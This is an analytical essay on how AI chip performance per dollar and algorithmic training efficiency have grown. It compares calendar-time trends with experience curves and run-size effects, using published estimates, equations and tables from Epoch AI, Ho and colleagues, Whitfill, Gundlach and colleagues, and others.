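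The surge came almost entirely from extra spending, but by 2025 better value contributed about as much. Epoch AI's sales records for AMD, Huawei and Amazon begin in 2024, which slightly inflates the first row.

The last column is the product of the other two, so computing capacity can be misleading as the cumulative input. A better chip adds more capacity by definition, which means capacity and performance per dollar would tend to rise together even if volume had no effect. The number of chips sold, or of silicon wafers processed, would be a safer measure of experience.

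### Prices, export rules and number formats

The result is only weak evidence for the time trend, or at least against an experience curve that acts within a year, because the price data could hardly have revealed learning in the factory. Epoch AI uses a single price for most chips throughout the period. The exception is the H100, whose assumed price falls from $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025. If Nvidia's suppliers became better at making a chip and its cost fell by a fifth, the saving would not appear in the series unless Nvidia passed it on, and during a shortage it had little reason to do so. Demand for AI chips still exceeds supply, according to Epoch AI's *Topic Overview* (2026). Scarcity therefore hides any effect of experience while volume is growing fastest. If supply later catches up and margins shrink, the resulting fall in prices will be easy to mistake for learning.

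Prices are also not directly comparable across companies. In this series, Google's TPU v6e delivers about 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's GB300. But Google's price is what it pays its manufacturing partners, while Nvidia's price includes Nvidia's profit. A shift in purchases from Nvidia to Google would therefore raise average performance per dollar even if neither company's chips improved.

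Export controls also lowered the average. In 2024, Nvidia sold large numbers of H20s, a reduced-performance chip made for China to comply with American rules. The H20 offers about a third of the H100's performance per dollar. Without it, average performance per dollar would have risen by about 12 per cent a year between early 2023 and mid-2024, instead of the roughly 5 per cent measured from the start to the end of that period. Even 12 per cent is slow compared with the growth that followed.

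Lower numerical precision is a different source of apparent progress, and Epoch AI's series mostly excludes it. AI developers have moved from 16-bit numbers to 8-bit ones, and a chip that performs 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second can often perform 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations. The series multiplies the number of operations by the number of bits, so the chip gets the same score in both formats. A series that counted only operations would show a doubling when developers changed format, although the chip was the same. Going from 16 bits to 4 gives two such doublings and leaves few bits to remove, so a forecaster should not extrapolate these gains along with the rest. Training with less precise numbers also depends on better methods, so it is easy to count the same gain twice, under hardware and under algorithms.

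Estimates of the underlying pace vary. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) puts the growth of operations per dollar at about 35 per cent a year, which is below the lower end of Epoch AI's confidence interval. Peak operations can also understate how much chips improve in practice. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, finds that the capacity to run AI agents grew nearly twice as much as computing capacity measured in 8-bit operations. Hardware efficiency may therefore follow different trends for training models and for running them.

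### One generation is close to one observation

Chip companies improve their products in steps. Buyers in 2023 were mostly getting the H100, whose performance was fixed, and the big gain came when Blackwell sales began in late 2024. Nvidia had probably started designing Blackwell before most of the surge in demand, so its timing is weak evidence about whether high volume leads to better chips. The surge may have paid for research that will only appear in later generations. The latest sales figures are also hard to interpret, because Epoch AI sees signs of a further slowdown but cannot tell whether they reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation, Rubin.

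Comparing chips further apart reduces this problem. In constant dollars, Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did at its launch in 2016, and Epoch AI calculates that it gives about 37 times the performance per dollar. Over about nine years, that is also 49 per cent a year. Performance per dollar therefore improved about as fast over the whole period as it has since 2023, even though sales grew exceptionally fast in the later years. A time trend predicts this, but the comparison relies on two chips and their estimated prices.

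Epoch AI estimates that the world's total AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If AI chips had improved with this total at the exponent of 0.85 from the older transistor data, their performance per dollar would have risen about 2.8-fold a year. The transistor time trend would have given 1.65-fold. The measured figure of 1.49-fold is much closer to the time trend, but the comparison is rough because a transistor's price and a chip's performance per dollar are different quantities.

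The experience curve may have failed here because AI capacity is the wrong input. AI chips come from factories that also make processors for phones and computers, and advances in those factories benefit all of these chips. Redwood Research guessed in May 2025 that AI chips used about 15 per cent of the relevant manufacturing capacity. If so, tripling AI chip output would raise the factories' annual production by only 30 per cent. An experience curve based on total chip production would have predicted a much smaller response to the AI boom, and the evidence since 2023 does not contradict that prediction.

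## Algorithmic efficiency measured per year

Researchers infer algorithmic efficiency from how much compute models used and how well they performed. Some find the least compute any model had needed to reach a fixed score by each date. Others fit an equation to many models of different sizes and dates, and attribute any improvement that compute and data don't explain to the passage of time.

### The least compute that reaches a fixed score

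Hernandez and Brown chose as their target the accuracy of AlexNet, the 2012 network that set off the current interest in deep learning. On the ImageNet test, AlexNet's five best guesses included the right label for 79.1 per cent of images. They retrained most of the later networks from public code and counted the operations each needed to match that score. OpenAI published the networks that set a record, measuring operations in units of a trillion per second sustained for a day.

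| Network | Date | Compute to match AlexNet | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | June 2012 | 3.1 | 1× |
| GoogLeNet | September 2014 | 0.71 | 4.3× |
| MobileNet | April 2017 | 0.28 | 11× |
| ShuffleNet | July 2017 | 0.15 | 21× |
| ShuffleNet v2 | June 2018 | 0.12 | 25× |
| EfficientNet | May 2019 | 0.069 | 44× |

The 44-fold gain means that the compute required halved every 16 months on average, a 1.7× gain in efficiency per year. Progress was very uneven, however. The compute required fell by 60 per cent in the 31 months after GoogLeNet, then almost halved in the next three months.

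The result also depends on when AlexNet's developers stopped training. They made 90 passes through the images, but 62 would have given an accuracy of 78.8 per cent. With that slightly lower target, Hernandez and Brown would have measured a gain of 30× instead of 44×. The choice of task matters even more, as the compute needed for a fixed quality of English-to-French translation fell 61-fold in three years, halving every six months.

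Such a series can begin only once a model has reached the score. Hernandez and Brown's series therefore leaves out the advances that first made AlexNet's accuracy possible, which they think were probably larger than the gains they could measure.

The method makes no assumption about what causes progress, because the date serves only as the horizontal axis. Hernandez and Brown's 25-fold gain up to 2018 came while the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold, so a forecaster could equally report an experience exponent of 0.26 on run size. (In the table itself, each record run is smaller than the last, so larger runs can't have produced the gains directly. They could have done so indirectly, by teaching researchers better methods.)

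Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) tried the same approach on text in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. The compute needed to match Megatron-LM, GPT-2 and Gopher halved every 14.9, 5.9 and 6.9 months respectively. They did not rely on these figures, because the rate varied by a factor of 2.5 depending on the model chosen, and few later models were comparable.

### A scaling law with the date in it

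Fitting an equation lets researchers use models that never reached the same score. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) did this for ImageNet in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, using about a hundred models, according to Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress*. They estimated that better algorithms halved the compute required every nine months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 4 to 25 months. That is 2.5× a year. Hernandez and Brown found 1.7× on the same test, which falls within the interval.

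For language models, Ho and colleagues started from a scaling law, an equation that predicts loss from the size of a model and the amount of training data:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

*L* is the loss, *N* the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) and *D* the number of tokens in the training data. *E* is the loss that would remain however large *N* and *D* became. The exponents α and β determine how quickly loss falls as *N* and *D* grow.

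They then assumed that each parameter and each token becomes more useful every year, at constant rates α′ and β′:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = N e^{\alpha'(Y-Y_0)}, \qquad D_{\text{eff}} = D e^{\beta'(Y-Y_0)}$$

*Y* is the model's publication date and *Y*₀ a reference date. Putting these effective quantities into the scaling law gives the equation they fitted:

$$L = E + A\,N^{-\alpha}\,e^{-\alpha_{\text{year}}\,t} + B\,D^{-\beta}\,e^{-\beta_{\text{year}}\,t}$$

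Here *t* = *Y* − *Y*₀ is the number of years since the reference date, α_year = αα′ and β_year = ββ′.

The middle step assumes that efficiency depends on calendar time. Two models with the same *N*, *D* and publication date get the same predicted loss, no matter who trained them. In the model, efficiency would keep rising at the same rate even if every laboratory stopped doing research. Replacing each exponential with a power of cumulative compute, (*X*/*X*₀)^*b*, would turn the equation into an experience curve. Ho and colleagues compared about 90 variants of their model, but efficiency changes with the date in all of them, so the comparison did not test time against experience.

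Training compute is roughly 6*ND*, so the growth rates of the two kinds of efficiency add up. With the fitted values, the total is

$$\frac{\alpha_{\text{year}}}{\alpha} + \frac{\beta_{\text{year}}}{\beta} = \frac{0.004}{0.068} + \frac{0.036}{0.040} \approx 0.96$$

a year in logarithms, which halves the compute requirement every 8.7 months. Ho and colleagues report a median of 8.4 months from repeated resampling of the data, with a 95 per cent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. They used 231 models from 2012 to 2023. Neither time term is statistically distinguishable from zero by itself. The total is better determined because when one term comes out too high, the other tends to come out too low.

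The version that Ho and colleagues published at the NeurIPS conference later in 2024 keeps the headline estimate of about eight months but widens the 90 per cent confidence interval to 2 to 22 months, or a yearly gain of between 1.5× and 64×. Their preferred equation now gives 6.1 months. The older figures remain in use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives 2× to 6× a year, which matches the original interval, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) still builds on the 8.4-month estimate.

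*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this kind of estimate to the Solow residual, the growth in output that growth in labour and capital doesn't explain. Economists don't usually conclude from such a residual that the passage of time makes workers more productive. In language models, the residual includes new algorithms, better training data and anything else that improved over the period.

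### Time and compute rise together

A simplified equation shows why the split between time and compute is so fragile. Suppose that the logarithm of loss falls by β for each unit rise in the logarithm of compute *C*, and by γ each year because of better methods:

$$\ln L = \text{constant} - \beta \ln C - \gamma Y$$

If compute has grown at a steady rate *r*, then ln *C* is itself a constant plus *rY*, and the equation becomes

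$$\ln L = \text{constant} - (\beta r + \gamma)\,Y$$

The data now reveal only the total yearly fall, *s* = β*r* + γ. Any β fits, as long as γ makes up the difference. The growth rate of algorithmic efficiency is γ/β, because a year of better methods reduces loss as much as a rise of γ/β in ln *C*. It equals

$$\frac{\gamma}{\beta} = \frac{s}{\beta} - r$$

Suppose compute quadruples every year and loss falls by 0.10 a year in logarithms. These values of β then fit equally well:

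| Assumed β | Yearly fall in loss credited to compute | Yearly fall credited to better methods | Implied efficiency gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.069 | 0.031 | 1.8× |
| 0.04 | 0.055 | 0.045 | 3.0× |
| 0.03 | 0.042 | 0.058 | 7.0× |
| 0.02 | 0.028 | 0.072 | 37× |

Sahal's problem applies here too. Also, even if we knew that better methods arrive with time, we couldn't measure how fast they arrive without knowing β.

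Not all models lie on the trend, and the exceptions make an estimate possible. A participant in the online discussion of *Revisiting algorithmic progress* confirms that the vision study separated time from scale by using models trained with unusual amounts of compute for their year. Such models are scarce. Techniques designed for large runs often do worse than older methods when scaled down, so researchers have little reason to train small models with the latest methods. According to the same discussion, this makes compute and data look more important than they are.

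Ho and colleagues also acknowledge that scaling and better algorithms have historically arrived together. They calculate that, between 2014 and 2023, algorithms contributed as much as a 22,000-fold rise in compute would have, while actual compute rose about a million-fold. Spread over nine years, the algorithmic gain is 3× a year. Set against the growth in compute, it is an exponent of 0.72. (Ho and colleagues warn that no direct comparison in their data shows even a 10,000-fold gain.)

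One of their checks comes close to testing the two models. They describe a sharp rise in the compute used for language models around 2018 and 2019, so an experience curve would predict faster algorithmic progress from about then. When they split the data at the start of each year from 2016 to 2020, progress was faster after every split, but the difference was large only for the 2017 split, which came before the rise in compute. They consider the test too weak to detect modest changes, so it provides little support for either model.

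### Whitfill's objection

Models with unusual compute for their year are useful only if their methods are typical of that year. In *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, Whitfill (2025) argues that their methods probably aren't typical, because laboratories choose how much compute to use after seeing how well their methods work.

For simplicity, Whitfill keeps only the data term of the scaling law and adds a term for differences between laboratories:

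$$\ln L = \ln B - \beta \ln D - \beta_{\text{year}}(Y-Y_0) - \beta\varepsilon$$

ε measures how much better a laboratory's methods are than the average for that date. Researchers can't observe it, so they leave it out of the regression. If ε is correlated with the size of the dataset, the estimate of β absorbs part of its effect.

The direction of the bias depends on which laboratories train the larger models. If laboratories with better methods also do larger runs, the regression attributes some of the gains from those methods to scale, so it overestimates β and understates algorithmic progress. The bias reverses if better methods let a laboratory compete with smaller runs. Whitfill finds both cases plausible. A company with strong engineers may be good at both gathering data and designing algorithms, but a company that is already ahead has less need to pay for a huge run.

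Whitfill simulated the effect using the dates and dataset sizes from the 2024 study. With a true growth rate of 45 per cent a year, the estimate was 16.5 per cent when the correlation between skill and dataset size was 0.5, and 93 per cent when it was −0.5. The size of the error depends on how much laboratories are assumed to differ.

In experiments that vary the amount of data and keep the algorithm fixed, β is about 0.37, whereas Ho and colleagues' fitted value is 0.04. Dividing the same β_year by the larger exponent lowers the estimated rate of algorithmic progress by a factor of about nine, so a halving time of eight months would become six years. Whitfill describes this as a first-pass argument because the two exponents could differ for many other reasons.

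Selection bias alone probably can't account for a gap that large. The ninefold figure corrects β but keeps the fitted time term, and in Whitfill's formulas any selection that lowers β also raises the time term. Correcting both gives a growth rate of roughly 0.10 − 0.89*r*, where *r* is the logarithmic growth of datasets. That rate is negative, meaning algorithms got worse, if datasets grew by more than about 12 per cent a year, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts their growth at 2.5× a year. Ho and colleagues attribute the low exponent mainly to the range of model sizes in their data, which seems a likelier explanation for most of the gap.

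This calculation does not resolve the general objection. In Epoch AI's essay on software progress, Anson Ho, the first author of the 2024 study, accepts that its assumption of equal methods across laboratories is false. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that, over the period it covers, algorithmic improvements shared by all developers raised efficiency 7.5-fold, while differences between developers changed the compute needed for a given ability by up to 61-fold. When developers differ this much, even a modest correlation between skill and run size could distort a yearly rate. The study also finds that compute at the frontier grew nearly 5,000-fold. Attributing the shared improvement to that growth would give an exponent of about 0.24, a third of the one implied by the 2024 study.

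### Estimates that include recent models

One way to reduce this bias is to measure the effect of compute among models that share a training recipe. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, took this approach. First they needed a measure of ability that lasts longer than a single test, since most tests become too easy within a year or two. They combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale, on which a model scores 50 per cent when its ability equals the benchmark's difficulty. They then described ability as

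$$\text{ability} = k \ln C + b$$

where *k* is the effect of compute and *b* the quality of the method. Three generations of Meta's Llama models, each with four sizes, gave an average *k* of 0.168. Among the most capable models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, so the yearly gain is *e*^(0.297/0.168), or about 6×.

This answers part of Whitfill's objection, but the estimate now depends on 12 models from one company. The Llama 2 family alone gives 4× a year, and Llama 3.1 gives 20× because its *k* is lower. With statistical error included, the range is 1× to 50×. The central figure also changes to 9× if *b* is tracked using the models with the best methods at each date instead of the most capable ones.

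Scher (2025) returned to the fixed-score method and measured catch-up progress, which is how fast the compute needed for an ability falls once some model has demonstrated it. Epoch AI reports that the median rate across ability levels was 16× a year and that Scher's overall guess was 20×, with an 80 per cent range of 2× to 200×. At one level, the fitted line showed the required compute falling 30,000-fold a year.

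A few models released close together can easily produce such extremes. Epoch AI gives the example of GPT-5, which came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. Repeating that gain every month would multiply efficiency by 5¹², or about 244 million, in a year. It seems more likely that the two developers differed in efficiency. This kind of distortion is especially likely when a fixed-score series begins with an inefficiently trained model, just as Hernandez and Brown's result depended on AlexNet's last 28 passes.

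Catch-up can also be faster than progress at the frontier, because followers can train on the outputs of stronger models. The catch-up rate is relevant for predicting when more developers will be able to afford an existing ability, but it may be too high for predicting what the largest developers can do next.

In the 2026 essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho's best guess is about 10× a year, with an 80 per cent range of 2× to 50×. This is his personal judgement rather than a fitted result, and it covers all training compute, including the later training that turns a base model into a reasoning model or an assistant. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* notes that in 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed about 4× a year.

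| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Image classification, 2012–2019 | 1.7× | None given |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Image classification | 2.5× | 1.4× to 8× |
| Ho and colleagues, first 2024 version | Pretraining of language models, 2012–2023 | 2.7× | 1.8× to 6.3× |
| Ho and colleagues, NeurIPS version, preferred equation | The same | 3.9× | 2.1× to 12× |
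| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Ability on many benchmarks | 6× | 1× to 50× |
| Scher, overall guess | Catch-up progress | 20× | 2× to 200× |
| Anson Ho's personal guess in the Epoch AI essay, 2026 | All training of language models | 10× | 2× to 50× |

The later estimates are higher than the early ones, but this doesn't show that progress has accelerated. The early ones measure image labelling or text prediction, while the later ones use benchmarks that developers try to do well on and include at least some gains from post-training.

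*The Closing Window* (2026), which examines how governments could restrain advanced AI, cites estimates of efficiency gains from 3× to 60× a year. To keep the same ability out of reach for five years, a limit on training compute would have to fall by a factor of 243 at the lower rate and nearly 800 million at the higher one.

### From a yearly rate to a forecast

These studies make it very likely that algorithmic efficiency has improved faster than Moore's law, which is 1.4× a year, and probably several-fold a year. Training runs, research budgets and the number of researchers also grew over the same years, so a per-year rate does not show that the passage of time caused the improvement.

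Compute for frontier language models has grown about 5× a year since 2020. If Ho's guess of 10× is right and efficiency depends on run size, the exponent is ln 10/ln 5, or 1.43. If growth in run size slowed to 2× a year, efficiency would rise by only 2.7× a year, whereas a time trend would still predict 10×. The ends of Ho's range would give 1.3× and 5.4× instead of 2.7×. A forecast based on an experience curve therefore has all the uncertainty of the yearly estimates, because its exponent is calculated from them.

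Whitfill recommends experiments that assign compute or algorithms at random, or data in which something unrelated to the quality of a laboratory's methods changed how much compute it used. Either would give a better estimate of β and so a more reliable yearly rate, but neither would show whether that rate depends on calendar time or on compute. Finding that out would require varying how much compute researchers have and measuring how quickly they find better methods.

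## Efficiency gains that depend on the size of the training run

If training methods had become ten times more efficient each year, they would have improved a millionfold in the six years between OpenAI's GPT-2 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. In Epoch AI's essay on software progress, Anson Ho finds this hard to believe because the two models have fairly similar designs. He thinks better data explains part of the discrepancy. Another part may come from scale-dependent gains, where a few inventions save more compute as training runs grow.

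### How one invention produces a growing gain

Pretraining loss falls along a power law as compute rises. After subtracting the loss that no amount of compute could remove, suppose that an old method and a new one follow

$$L_1 = A_1 C^{-\alpha_1}, \qquad L_2 = A_2 C^{-\alpha_2}$$

On a log-log plot these are straight lines with slopes set by α₁ and α₂. A developer trains a model with the new method and run size *C*. To match it, the old method needs a larger amount of compute *C*′, such that

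$$A_1 C'^{-\alpha_1} = A_2 C^{-\alpha_2}$$

Solving for *C*′ and dividing by *C* gives the compute-equivalent gain:

$$G(C) = \frac{C'}{C} = \left(\frac{A_1}{A_2}\right)^{1/\alpha_1} C^{\,\alpha_2/\alpha_1 - 1}$$

If the slopes are equal, the power of *C* is zero and the gain is the same in every run. If the new method has the steeper slope, the gain grows with run size. With slopes of 0.05 and 0.06, for example, the power is 0.2, so making runs 100 times larger multiplies the gain by 2.5. A method with a 4× gain in small runs would have a 10× gain in the larger ones.

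### Replacing components one at a time

Gundlach and colleagues first looked for the inventions behind the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues had estimated up to 2023. They took a small modern Transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, and replaced one component at a time with its predecessor. They measured how much more compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that all versions could reach.

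The largest saving, 1.87×, came from applying normalisation before each main operation, as modern networks do, instead of after it. Normalisation keeps the numbers inside the network in a stable range. AdamW, a procedure for adjusting the model's parameters during training, saved 1.67× compared with a simpler procedure. A newer way of encoding the order of words saved 1.44×, and a newer activation function saved 1.17×. Different schedules for the learning rate, which sets how large each adjustment is, made less than 5 per cent difference.

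Even these modest gains don't multiply. Multiplying the separate gains from four changes made since the first Transformers gives a saving of 3.55×, but reversing all four at once showed a saving of only 1.33×. With the switch to Transformers from LSTMs (older networks that read text one token at a time) included, the product was 21.7× and the measured total was 7.9×. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might work far worse than it did in a Model T. Testing parts separately therefore exaggerates what each one contributed.

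### LSTMs and Transformers at different sizes

These tests used runs of only about 10¹⁵ FLOP. To see whether the gains grow with scale, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers of many sizes, starting at 1.6 million parameters and reaching about 20 million for LSTMs and 29 million for Transformers. They trained all of them on the same web text and chose learning rates separately for each type of network. They subtracted an irreducible loss of 1.9 and fitted a power law to the best results at each amount of compute.

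| Network | Slope α | Coefficient *A* |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.067 | 39.7 |
| Early Transformer | 0.089 | 74.9 |
| Modern Transformer | 0.093 | 86.2 |

The two Transformers have nearly the same slope, so the later improvements did little to change how performance scales. The switch from LSTMs changed it a lot. Putting the first and last rows into the formula gives

$$G(C) \approx 9.4 \times 10^{-6}\; C^{\,0.388}$$

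| Size of the Transformer run (FLOP) | Gain over an LSTM |
|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 15× |
| 10¹⁸ | 91× |
| 10²⁰ | 540× |
| 10²² | 3,200× |

Most of this table is extrapolation. According to Epoch AI's essay, the gain reached 26× at about 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP in the original 2025 experiments. If the slopes hold in larger runs, then with run size growing 4.1× a year, this single invention looks like an efficiency gain of 1.73× a year, which is faster than Moore's law.

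### Dividing compute between the model and its data

The other strongly scale-dependent change corrected how developers divided compute between model size and training text. With a fixed amount of compute, they can train a larger model on less text or a smaller one on more. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended using most of any increase in compute to enlarge the model. Given 100 times the compute, a developer would make the model 29 times larger and use 3.5 times as much text. Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that both should grow about equally, or roughly tenfold each for the same increase. They trained a model called Chinchilla on this principle, so the change is known as Chinchilla rebalancing. The 2020 recommendation was wrong partly because it was based on small models.

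Gundlach and colleagues used Hoffmann's equation for loss to calculate the gain from correcting the older recommendation. The two recommendations perform almost equally well at 10¹⁸ FLOP. Above that, the gain grows to 1.2× at 10²⁰ FLOP, 3.4× at 10²² and 9.4× at 2 × 10²³, because models that follow the older recommendation are increasingly short of data. The gain doesn't follow a simple power law, and it is also larger for very small runs, at about 2.6× for 10¹⁶ FLOP.

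For the largest runs of 2023, the latest version of the study extrapolates a total gain of 3,360× over LSTMs. The switch to Transformers and the rebalancing account for a factor of about 1,270, or 88 per cent of the gain on a logarithmic scale, and everything else accounts for a factor of less than 3. (The first version, from 2025, gave 6,930× and 89 per cent.) The earlier estimate of 22,000× is 6.5 times the latest figure. Better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens and many small improvements that nobody tested could explain the difference.

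### The growth rate depends on the baseline

A "mixture of experts" Transformer uses only part of its network for each token, and Gundlach and colleagues assume that this design always halves the compute required. If developers keep training larger models of this kind, the models' efficiency relative to LSTMs rises by 63 per cent a year. (The slopes in the table above imply slightly more, about 73 per cent.) Their efficiency relative to ordinary Transformers stays constant at 2×.

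Both measurements are correct, but the growth rate against LSTMs only describes how far LSTMs would have fallen behind by now. It does not show that the next Transformer will need less compute than today's to reach the same result.

A forecaster can mistakenly count the same efficiency gain twice. On the fitted slopes, making a training run ten times larger lowers a Transformer's reducible loss by 19 per cent. Starting from the LSTM's slope and adding the efficiency gain, which grows with the size of the run, gives the same result. Adding that gain to the Transformer's slope gives a fall of 26 per cent, which is too large because the Transformer's steeper slope already includes the gain. The forecast must therefore use the same baseline for the slope and the efficiency gain.

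### Compute or time?

Gundlach and colleagues suggest that compute, not time, may explain most measured progress, and their figures allow a rough check. The full set of changes improves efficiency 7.9× in runs of about 10¹⁵ FLOP, roughly the size their compute trend implies for the largest runs of 2012. By 2023, runs had grown enough that the same changes improved efficiency 3,360×. Growth in run size therefore multiplied the gain by about 425, which is three-quarters of the total on a logarithmic scale.

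However, the result depends on the order of the calculation. If runs had grown but nobody had invented the Transformer, there would have been no efficiency gain over LSTMs. Larger runs did make the invention far more valuable. The figures are strong evidence against a model in which efficiency rises at the same rate whatever happens to run size, but much weaker evidence about what leads researchers to new architectures.

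*Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, an essay from the research organisation Forethought, makes a similar comparison using figures from the first version of the study. Between 2017 and 2025, efficiency rose 21,400-fold (doubling about every 7 months) if training runs grew as they actually did, but only 155-fold (doubling about every 13 months) if they stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. Nearly all of the 155-fold gain came from the switch to Transformers, so progress at that size has been much slower since.

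Progress under a permanent limit on run size may not be equally slow. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* accepts that past inventions favoured large runs, but points out that researchers may have looked for such inventions because they expected runs to grow. If compute stopped growing, they would have more reason to look for methods that work well in small runs, as some university laboratories already do. There is little historical evidence of how well they would succeed, because the largest developers have rarely had to try.

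### A long extrapolation from small models

The LSTM experiments used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, so a forecast for 2023 extends the results by about five orders of magnitude. Over that distance, small errors in the slopes cause large errors in the forecast. In a sensitivity analysis, Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference between the two slopes by 25 per cent in either direction, while keeping the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed. The total gain ranged from 485× to 35,860×, which includes the older estimate of 22,000×. The two scale-dependent changes accounted for most of the gain throughout this range, so that conclusion is firmer than the 3,360× figure.

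The statistical error in the fits is tiny, but it doesn't cover the possibility that a better-tuned LSTM would scale differently. Gundlach and colleagues found that turning off dropout, a setting that disables random parts of a network during training, lowered one LSTM's loss from 6.5 to 5.9. On their fitted curve, an LSTM would need about eight times the compute to improve that much. Other settings could also matter, and researchers have spent far more effort tuning large Transformers than large LSTMs. Better LSTM tuning would reduce the efficiency gain but leave it dependent on scale if it helped equally at every size, and could remove both the gain and its dependence on scale if it helped mainly in larger runs.

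*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) benchmarked 11 optimisers and found that many reported speed-ups over the AdamW optimiser largely disappeared once AdamW was tuned properly. The speed-up from the best alternatives also shrank as models grew, falling to 1.1× at 1.2 billion parameters. Efficiency gains can therefore shrink with scale, and a gain measured only in small models may not hold at the frontier.

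The measured gain from switching to Transformers also depends on which LSTM is used as the baseline. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025) reports that a modernised relative of the LSTM reaches lower training loss than a Transformer for the same compute, so switching from that network to a Transformer would reduce efficiency. This doesn't undermine the historical comparison, because the newer network didn't exist in 2012. But it suggests that other architectures can also scale well, and that the measured gain partly reflects how little work went into them.

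Other evidence supports the claim that efficiency gains depend on the size of the training run. Gundlach and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Droppo and Elibol that also found a steeper slope for Transformers than for LSTMs, in speech models. Gundlach and colleagues may even have understated how much gains depend on scale, because they gave mixtures of experts a constant gain of 2×. Forethought cites two studies that both found the advantage of mixtures of experts grows with run size, though one estimates a gain of 7× at 10²² FLOP and the other a much larger gain of 20× at only 10²⁰ FLOP.

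### Better data as the main cause

Gundlach and colleagues trained and tested every model on the same collection of web text, so their experiments could not detect gains from better data. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), the AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that better data produced most recent progress. He compares Meta's Llama 2 with Alibaba's later Qwen3, which performs far better despite having almost the same architecture and training set-up. He thinks this is mostly because developers replaced uncurated web pages with larger collections of text, much of it synthetic, that closely match the tasks they want models to do.

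Millidge relied mainly on experience in the field and presented little detailed evidence. He proposed settling the question by training old and new model designs on both old and new data, using the same compute each time.

Patel and Han ran an experiment much like this, published in September 2026 as *pretraining progress is mostly data*. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one public training recipe and one public text dataset. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, and the datasets ranged from pages linked by Reddit users to a heavily filtered selection of the whole web. They trained models on combinations of recipe and dataset with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks, most of them multiple-choice.

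At the largest size, six years of better data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and six years of better recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Data accounted for about two-thirds of the two gains combined on a logarithmic scale. Patel and Han describe the two kinds of improvement as mostly independent, because adding their separate effects explained most of the variation in scores. But the compute savings didn't multiply. The combined gain was 1.57× a year, or about 15× over six years, while the product of the two factors is 44×. As with the components that Gundlach and colleagues tested, combining separate measurements overstates the total.

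The two studies conflict less than they appear to. GPT-2 was already a Transformer, so Patel and Han's comparison, which starts there, excludes the switch to Transformers that produced the largest gain in the other study. Both find that changes to the Transformer recipe since GPT-2 have saved little compute in small runs. The 12.0× gain from data was also measured on particular benchmarks, where training data that resembles the questions helps more than it would with pretraining loss.

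It is less clear whether the data gains would be as large at the frontier. Patel and Han point out that a small model has little capacity to waste on poor text, whereas a large one can absorb almost anything useful. Strict filtering may also leave so little text that a large model has to train on it many times, which works less well than using a bigger collection of lower average quality. Forethought cites a study in which filtering helped at low compute but became counterproductive when compute was high enough. Gundlach and colleagues cite a comparison at 10²⁰ to 10²² FLOP in which one carefully filtered dataset reportedly gave a tenfold gain, though most common web datasets were within a factor of three of one another.

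If data gains shrink with scale while architectural gains grow, small experiments overstate the importance of data and understate the importance of architecture. Nobody has yet published results for the same grid of recipes and datasets at frontier scale, so the size of this effect is unknown.

### Progress without larger runs

Efficiency kept rising around 2025 even though training runs grew little, which suggests that not all efficiency gains come from larger runs. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article on the news site Transformer, describes reports that companies were no longer getting enough from scaling up pretraining. Many people saw GPT-4.5, a very large model that OpenAI released in February 2025, as a disappointment. Yet in his February 2026 essay for Epoch AI, Ho notes that abilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. He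 thinks better data explains this more easily than scale-dependent inventions do.

Training after pretraining is another likely cause. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the shift to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, was worth about a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. Running these models takes more compute, so this isn't a pure saving. The shift came after the period they studied, and their experiments on pretraining loss could not have captured it.

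Reasoning training may depend on scale. It rewards successful attempts, so a model has to be good enough to succeed sometimes, and Forethought thinks small models probably benefit much less. If so, earlier growth in run size made the later gains possible, but a formula based on current run size would still not have predicted when they came.

Abilities have also come to require less compute in training runs that were getting smaller. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* tracked the smallest model from a major developer that could score 15 per cent, after allowing for guessing, on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. The training compute required fell about 50-fold from early 2023, to roughly 10²¹·⁴ FLOP. Larger runs can't have caused this directly, though the small models may have learned from the outputs of larger ones.

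### Run size is not experience

The scaling experiments support using the size of the current run to predict efficiency, at least for pretraining. This differs from an experience curve, which predicts efficiency from cumulative compute. Gundlach and colleagues completed their final experiments in three days, using existing methods. The gain grew with the size of the model they were training, regardless of how many runs they had done before.

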